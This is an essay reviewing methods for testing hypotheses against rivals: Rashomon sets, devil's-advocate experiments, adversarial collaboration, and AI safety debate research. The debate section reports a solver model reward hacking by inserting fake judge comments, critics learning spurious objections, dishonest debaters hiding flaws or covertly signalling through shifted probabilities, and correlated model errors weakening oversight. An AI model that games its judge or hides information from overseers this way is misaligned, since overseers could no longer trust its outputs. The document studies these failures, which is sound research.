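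Newer models may be good at proposing the true cause when the problem is familiar. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at published cases of odd behaviour in language models, such as replying in Russian to an English prompt. The reported cause in that case was training data that paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. Given only a description of the behaviour, a Claude Opus model named the reported cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of samples for every case. The paper concludes that choosing between hypotheses may deserve more attention than generating them. This is a fair challenge to training a second model to propose rivals, although a few published cases about language models are probably easy for a language model to explain.

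With enough problems whose true answer has been planted, researchers could estimate how often a generator finds a true rival, and adjust their confidence when it finds nothing. But the planted rival may not be the strongest one. If the planted answer is bad drainage, a generator that proposes phosphorus is marked wrong, even though phosphorus is much harder than drainage to tell apart from nitrogen with the fertiliser test.

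#### A better-resourced generator

Another method is to give the same problem to a generator with more computing time, better tools or help from specialists. If it finds a stronger rival, the ordinary generator fell short by at least the difference in strength between the two generators' best rivals. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the ordinary generator found the strongest available rival, because both may miss the same hypotheses.

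Adding more language models may not remove those blind spots. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) studied creative tasks, such as story writing, and found that each additional model contributed few human answers that the others had missed. Together, the models still covered less than a comparison group of people did, and larger models had no consistent advantage. All 26 models in Bao and colleagues' study also proposed null hypotheses too rarely. The better-resourced generator should therefore be a different kind of system, perhaps a specialist in the field or a program that searches through equations.

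#### Sets of equally accurate models

Machine-learning researchers have a name for the collection of admissible rivals. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type that predicts the data nearly as well as a reference model. With h₀ as the reference and ε as the tolerance, a model h belongs to the set if

error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

If the reference model gets 10% of past cases wrong and the tolerance is two percentage points, the set contains every model that gets at most 12% wrong. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) credits the idea to Leo Breiman's 2001 work. The paper defines *predictive multiplicity* as the case where some model in the set disagrees with the reference model on at least one input. An input on which they disagree is a candidate for the next experiment.

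For simple models, such as small decision trees, programs can list the whole set. For most others, they have to sample from it or search it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches for a model in the set with a chosen property, such as being less discriminatory. A search for the strongest rival would work the same way, but would look for the model closest to the favourite on the chosen test.

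*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small, varied sample closely reproduced the disagreement among roughly two million decision trees. A small sample could still miss the strongest rival, however, because that rival may be a single unusual member of the full set.

Agreement in predictions can also hide different explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates disagreement about predictions from differences in the features that models rely on. For example, two models might both predict which planting beds will fail, one from soil chemistry and the other from distance to the fence, and their predictions might agree until someone moves the fence. The paper also notes that a set built by repeated training contains only the models that the chosen training methods can produce.

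### Rivals nobody has thought of

All these methods depend on rivals that a person or program can already describe. Kyle Stanford calls the difficulty this leaves the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating every rival they could think of, and that their successors then replaced it with one nobody had considered, even though the earlier evidence supported both about equally well.

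One of Stanford's cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, which proposed that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that form the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Eliminating the other theories Darwin did consider would not have revealed this one.

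The missing rivals pose a more serious challenge than Kukla's recipes for writing mimics, because they were real theories that later experiments could test. One could reply that modern science overlooks less because it has many more researchers and better instruments. A rival generator might help for the same reason, but its training literature contains only explanations people have already conceived.

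A historical experiment could partly test this. Researchers would train a model only on texts written before a theory appeared, give it the evidence available then, and see whether it proposed the theory. A success would still involve a rival that somebody has since thought of.

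## Studies of people: devil's advocates, joint experiments and false assurance

A short calculation shows how far a failed search for rivals should reassure a researcher. Call a rival *decisive* if it is admissible and would beat the favoured hypothesis in a fair test. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that such a rival exists, and let q be the probability that the adversary finds it if it does. An adversary can come back with nothing for two reasons. Either the rival exists and the adversary missed it, which has probability p(1 − q), or there is no such rival, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pq, so Bayes' rule gives

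probability that a decisive rival exists although the adversary found none = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

| Probability before the search (p) | After a weak adversary finds nothing (q = 0.2) | After a strong adversary finds nothing (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% |

Suppose the probability that a decisive rival exists starts at 50%. If a strong adversary fails to find one, the probability falls to 9%, but if a weak adversary fails, it falls only to 44%. Both adversaries submit the same report, "no serious rival found", so a researcher who mistakes the weak one for the strong one will be falsely assured that the probability is 9%, even though everyone reported honestly.

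The bottom row shows the risk in fields that keep overturning their theories. If Kyle Stanford is right that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own, p may be high, and even a good search leaves a lot of doubt. Researchers can estimate q with planted rivals, but they have to estimate p mostly by judgement.

The formula also assumes that somebody will test a decisive rival once the adversary finds it. But people can ignore a good objection, and much of the research on devil's advocates is about how listeners respond to objections.

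### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The Catholic Church introduced the practice in 1587 to challenge candidates for sainthood, according to *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the same article, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on whether the practice works.

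In the first, participants decided how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers expected from a pretest. Each participant then saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them beforehand. Two of the others always agreed with the participant, and in some groups the third did too. In other groups the third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases.

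Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to the two sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position than the first group did. This is the main evidence that role-played criticism can strengthen the view it attacks, but it is fairly weak because it concerns the thoughts people listed, not the awards they finally chose. Because the comparison is with sincere dissent, a devil's advocate might still be better than no critic.

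Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the researchers typed objections from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The other members were told that the first kind disagreed with the script and that the second agreed with it, but were told nothing about the third's real opinion. Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

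Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any other condition. What the group knew about the advocate's opinion made no difference. Most surprisingly, the advocate was less effective than the sincere dissenter even when the whole group knew that the advocate agreed with the script. The two then held the same view and used the same words, and the only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate for the criticism. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

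Both experiments used scripts that fixed the arguments, so they measure what listeners do with an objection once somebody has raised it, not q. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, let the arguments vary. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others didn't, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

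Other experiments have found benefits from devil's advocacy. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that just talked, although they also had more personal conflict. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that earlier research found gains from the technique over relying on an expert without structured disagreement. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's because they compare the advocate with ordinary discussion or expert advice, not with a sincere dissenter. An assigned critic is probably better than none for some decisions, but a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees.

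### Asking one analyst to consider alternatives

A less demanding approach is to have people criticise their own reasoning. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston on a strategy called "consider the opposite". Participants imagined how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way, and this made them less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. A program could run the same check on an experimenter model by reversing a result in its prompt and testing whether its assessment of the method changes. The strategy helps people weigh existing evidence more fairly, but it doesn't supply rival hypotheses they haven't thought of.

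Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. The most likely hypothesis is supposed to be the one with the least evidence against it. This rule favours vague hypotheses such as "some kind of stress", because no observation counts against them.

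Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to either a half-day of training in the method or no training. Each analyst then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The correct answer under Bayes' rule was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46%.

| Measure | Trained analysts | Untrained analysts |
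|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

Picking a tribe at random would have been right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. The training did encourage analysts to think about which facts were informative, which is the skill an experimenter needs. But it also seems to have led them to neglect the sizes of the tribes, which the method doesn't take into account. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Some of the percentages for untrained analysts leave out people whose working was unclear.

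*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the probabilities given by trained and untrained analysts. The trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

Earlier studies, which Dhami and colleagues review, were smaller and had mixed results. One with 24 participants found that the method reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who were less biased at the start. In another, nine groups of three students all used the method, and every group still favoured its initial hypothesis. The bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs.

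Nearly everyone in the 2019 experiment identified all four hypotheses, because the task stated them. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a table helps people judge between known rivals, but it couldn't show whether the method helps them find new ones.

### Opponents who design the test together

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, offer a protocol for adversarial collaboration between human scientists. Before the experiment, the opponents identify results that would change their minds at least a little and say how they would interpret results they don't expect. A neutral arbiter records these commitments, collects the data and controls its publication. The opponents accept in advance that the first experiment won't settle the matter, so each side may then propose one more. An *Erratum* (2001) adds that Edwin Locke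 had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

The dispute was about a fictional woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman thought people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought some people misread the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean every guest was both, and "bank tellers and feminists" could likewise mean everyone in either group.

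Hertwig proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers *and are* active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the error would vanish. Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. In the first experiment, the students also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig proposed removing this item for the second experiment. Kahneman proposed five extra items for the third, which students ranked along with the main one. The table gives the average estimates.

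| Experiment | Extra items | Bank tellers | Both, worded with "and" | Both, worded with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had expected the extra items to matter. Both had also predicted that the error would disappear with the wording "bank tellers *who are* feminists", but it persisted in the first experiment.

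Afterwards, Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions stop people from judging by resemblance. They still disagreed about why the extra items mattered. But the collaboration produced a new explanation to investigate, that people respond differently when a question invites them to compare categories. This explanation came from the data rather than from either researcher's original theory.

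A later replication supported Kahneman's position on the original question. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* tested 1,032 people and found the error again with the Linda story. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports no support for the ambiguity explanation but lists the overall outcome as mixed because a second story, about a man named James, produced no error.

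### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the same approach on a much larger scale. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself and is found mainly in the back of the cortex. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this. Proponents of both theories and a neutral team agreed on predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the final results.

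*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

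| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | *Predicted:* the back of the cortex. *Found:* both the category and the orientation of images there. | *Predicted:* the prefrontal cortex too. *Found:* category, but little or no sign of orientation. |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | *Predicted:* activity at the back that lasts as long as the image. *Found:* such activity at 25 of 657 electrodes, but no lasting trace of orientation. | *Predicted:* prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears. *Found:* bursts when it appears, but the full pattern at none of 655 electrodes. |
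| Which areas synchronise? | *Predicted:* lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex. *Found:* none that lasted. | *Predicted:* brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. *Found:* none on the agreed measure, some on an exploratory one. |

The consortium considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing burst at the end of an image the most serious challenge to the workspace theory. The missing synchrony may reflect a lack of electrodes, because the test at the back of the brain had only 12 in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Equipment is a less likely explanation for the missing burst, because the same methods detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain.

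Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let each side publish its own interpretation with the results. But *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary on the first results, concluded that the workspace theory had done worse. More than 100 academics had called integrated information theory pseudoscience, a charge that Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined critically. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) argued that nobody could test the theory's core claims even in principle. The New York Times (2025) reported that the study had fallen into the kind of conflict its organisers had hoped to avoid.

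The critics of integrated information theory have a point, because the experiment tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not that theory's core mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that either side could respond to a failure by changing the location and keeping the core. Something similar may already be happening with the workspace theory's predictions about timing. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a plan for follow-up studies in monkeys and mice, the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when an image disappears. Dropping a failed prediction is honest, but it leaves the follow-up studies with less of the theory to test.

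The contest also provides little evidence about theories that weren't in it. The organisers picked these two because both are prominent, which doesn't make either one the strongest rival to the other. Several other theories share some of their predictions, so a success for either would have supported those theories too.

Adversarial collaboration adds a written record of who predicted what. The two-model scheme can copy this by fixing each rival's predictions before the test and having a program that neither model controls handle the data. It can't copy the human opponents' years of commitment to different theories, which the language-model agents that defended theories of categorisation also lacked.

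### A better incentive, but the same blind spots

A trained rival generator avoids some of the problems of a human devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial, and that colleagues may come to dislike the person objecting. A generator is rewarded for the strength of its rival hypotheses and has no relationships with colleagues to damage. The same paper describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' decisions under some conditions.

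Nemeth's main finding probably doesn't apply to the experimenter model, because a rival hypothesis that survives the test lowers the experimenter's reward whether or not the generator seems sincere. But it could apply to the people who read the results, since they will know that the generator is rewarded for disagreeing. A critic's objection also helps little if the judge can't recognise a good one.

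Shared blind spots are a bigger worry. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 three-person groups choose between four job candidates. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* reports that groups did poorly when every member started out preferring the same wrong candidate. Two models trained on much the same text could easily start out preferring the same wrong hypothesis.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more errors, and so do more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)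 also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and harder questions don't seem to explain much of the trend.

For example, suppose each model alone would find half of all decisive rivals, and p is 0.5. If the first model finds nothing, the probability that a decisive rival exists falls to 33%. The table shows the effect of a second unsuccessful search, where r is the correlation between the two models' misses. The chance that both models miss a decisive rival is 0.25 + 0.25r.

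| How closely the misses match | Both miss an existing rival | A decisive rival exists although neither found one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 25% | 20% |
| As similar as people's forecasting errors (r = 0.2) | 30% | 23% |
| As similar as the three models' errors (r = 0.77) | 44% | 31% |

At the models' level of similarity, the second search lowers the probability by less than three percentage points. This is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often two models miss the same rival hypotheses. Errors in forecasts may be more or less alike than missed explanations.

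Training the two models with opposed rewards should make them less alike, because the generator gets the most reward for proposing hypotheses the experimenter has not allowed for. But reinforcement learning can only reward proposals the generator makes. If neither model would ever propose bad drainage as an explanation, no number of training rounds will teach the generator to suggest it.

Shared blind spots can also distort the estimate of q. Researchers will tend to plant rivals from the published literature, which both models have probably read. A generator might find 90% of those but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. A researcher who relied on the first figure would then estimate the remaining risk at 9% when it was 44%.

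## Debate experiments, and what changes when a measurement is the judge

Finding the strongest rival hypothesis is useless if the judge can't tell it from a weak one. AI safety researchers have studied weak judges mainly through *debate*, a training method in which two models argue before a less capable judge. Their findings are relevant to the two-model scheme, where a measurement can replace the judge.

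### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models debating where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every argument about beaches and weather. If both models argue well, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about those they left out, because a model with a better reply would have used it.

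The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a model lies about how many prime numbers there are below a billion. It must also say how many there are in each half of that range. At least one of those figures is false, so the opponent picks the half with the false figure, and the model must divide that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players, a judge who can do only short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

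The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debater who writes out every step of a calculation and an opponent who points to a mistake. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, and with random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% if not. This supports making each rival hypothesis fix its predictions before the test. The players could choose pixels but couldn't fake them, so the experiment was closer to judging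 by measurement than to judging a verbal argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

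They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater claims it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. A quick test shows that one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. An honest debater who can't find the error can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical, and a dishonest debater can say that it, too, must have a mistake somewhere.

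One response is to make debaters write out their full argument in steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that an honest debater with realistic computing power can then win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But an expert's reasons often don't come broken down that way.

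### Putting probabilities on the pieces

*Prover-estimator debate*, which first appeared in 2025, lets the second debater admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
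3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these don't fit its earlier figure, the prover gains for having called the direction of the error correctly and loses for having called it wrongly.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and the process repeats. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim directly.

Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which it is. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one, probably a true one, for which the estimator was off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

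The honest prover pays for this protection, because the estimator can also put doubtful probabilities on a sound argument. The protocol guarantees an honest prover a win only if its argument is *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then an argument with stability ρ must satisfy

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because a 1% risk of error in each step can add up to a 10% risk for the whole chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse the majority, so ρ = 4.

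The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the chain, so training may have very little signal. The estimator's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q. One factor in the bound is q × 2^(3q), which is about 16,000 for four subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

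The protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) rejects unstable arguments even when they are right, which Brown-Cohen and Irving describe as a limit on usefulness rather than safety. They prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but leave open whether a judge can tell that the evidence is independent. Barnes replied that the result shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscation is a problem, since many true claims may have no stable argument. I think Barnes is right. Three additional authors later found an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version and fixed it by redefining stability.

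A judge can reach the correct verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) analyses a debater that must report probabilities accurately, within some margin of error. By shifting its reports slightly, the debater can convey information about an unrelated hypothesis without losing the debate. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for a consistent shift over several rounds reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

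This result is mathematical and did not involve trained language models, but a rival generator would have the same kind of freedom. If a lack of phosphorus and a lack of potassium were equally strong rivals, the generator could always propose the one that made a particular company's fertiliser look useful. Even if every experiment were sound, the reader would still get a biased impression.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

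In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, a model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, a critic attacked them, and a weaker model judged. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The proposer can improve even so, because training compares its attempts with one another, and a correct solution only has to be rated higher than a wrong one.

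Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a better result with harder problems and a stronger model. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

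Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver didn't develop this behaviour and stayed accurate. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

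To explain why the two experiments differed, Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so it had less to learn. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default.

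Some of their smaller findings matter for a rival generator. They told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to argue against every solution, but after training both nitpicked in the same way, so the reward affected their behaviour more than the instructions did. Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than runs without a critic, which supports training the second model. Runs that allowed draws also did no better. That is a reason for caution about any contest with an "unresolved" verdict, although a draw in a mathematics debate means something different from an experiment that can't separate two hypotheses.

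A trial of prover-estimator debate was much less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The models settled into degenerate strategies, exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or saying nothing informative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn through training, and argue that the models' size isn't the whole explanation.

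Their experiment can't show that. The theory assumes a prover that can break a problem down and answer the pieces, and a model this small may be unable to do either. In the untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed even to output a valid probability. Training ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates. The estimator was also trained directly for accurate probabilities instead of playing the zero-sum game. The result suggests that an equilibrium that is good in theory may be hard to reach in practice, but it is weak evidence of what larger models would do.

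### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judging without any training. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the strong model also argued for its answer. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with it. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score, which weights right and wrong answers equally, and how often the judge did its own checking in cases it got right.

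| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

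In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues can't say whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more, because there were only five pairings and the two always occurred together. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when they simplified the judge's instructions.

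Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, and nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement rather than from rebuttals. However, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they trained with a deliberately weakened judge, so rebuttals may matter more in training than in judging.

People and models seem to respond to debate differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single model arguing for one side produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

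The difference between those groups is less impressive than it looks because the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give, which left it more room to improve. It finished only nine points ahead, and with roughly 100 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Combining individual votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best human result, 65.3%.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is too sweeping because some models did benefit, but a project that plans to use a model as judge would have to test that particular model.

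### Replacing the judge with a measurement

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, as a debater judged by the rules of the game, so eloquence can't change the score. An experiment has some of the same advantage. Bold type, invented quotations and impersonating the judge all worked on model judges, but they can't affect how a seedling grows. The theory of doubly-efficient debate also allows a sensor reading, instead of a person's opinion, to settle the last disputed step.

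A measurement still depends on people or programs, and each of them can bias the contest between hypotheses. In the earlier example of the failing seedbed, the experimenter's hypothesis is a lack of nitrogen, the rival generator's is a lack of phosphorus, and both start with equal weight.

An experimenter that chooses the test can protect its favoured hypothesis by picking the general-purpose fertiliser, which barely separates the two hypotheses. As a safeguard, the generator could nominate a test too, much as Kahneman and Hertwig each proposed changes to their joint experiments. If the generator rated phosphorus as the real cause, the survival reward would lead it to nominate nitrogen alone. A program could then run whichever test had the larger expected information gain.

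That calculation uses the predictions someone wrote down for each hypothesis. "The soil lacks nitrogen" doesn't contain a number. If the experimenter writes the two predictions as 0.9 and 0.1, the test of nitrogen alone has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If it writes 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain rises to 0.92 bits, although the test is the same.

Now suppose the seedlings get nitrogen and don't recover. Phosphorus gave this result a probability of 0.9. How much the generator wins depends on how confidently someone wrote the nitrogen prediction:

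| Stated probability of recovery if nitrogen is the cause | Generator's survival reward |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 bits |
| 0.90 | 3.2 bits |
| 0.99 | 6.5 bits |

A generator writing the experimenter's predictions would have an incentive to overstate them, at 0.99 for example, while an experimenter that expects an unfavourable result has an incentive to hedge at 0.60. Each model should therefore write predictions only for its own hypothesis, before the test, and part of its reward should depend on their accuracy. Logarithmic scoring works well for this because a model scores best on average by reporting the probability it actually assigns. It doesn't help a hypothesis whose author translates it badly into predictions, as may have happened to the rule-based theory of categorisation.

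With the 0.9 prediction, results are noisy enough that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about four beds. That is practical for one dispute, but 10,000 rounds of training would need 40,000 beds. Debate theory can obscure how many samples are needed. The version of doubly-efficient debate that Holland and colleagues analyse needs a fixed number of samples to settle a disputed step, however long the argument is, but under typical settings that number runs into the millions.

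Training would probably have to rely on simulations, old experiments with known results, or a model that predicts what an experiment would show. With a predictive model, the debaters could again win by persuasion, because they could learn which descriptions of an experiment lead the model to a wrong prediction.

### Blaming the fertiliser

The experimenter could still respond that the fertiliser may have been spoiled. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with *auxiliary assumptions* about the equipment, the materials and everything else that has to go right. The *Duhem problem* is that when a prediction fails, we can infer that at least one of them is false, but not whether it is the hypothesis or an assumption.

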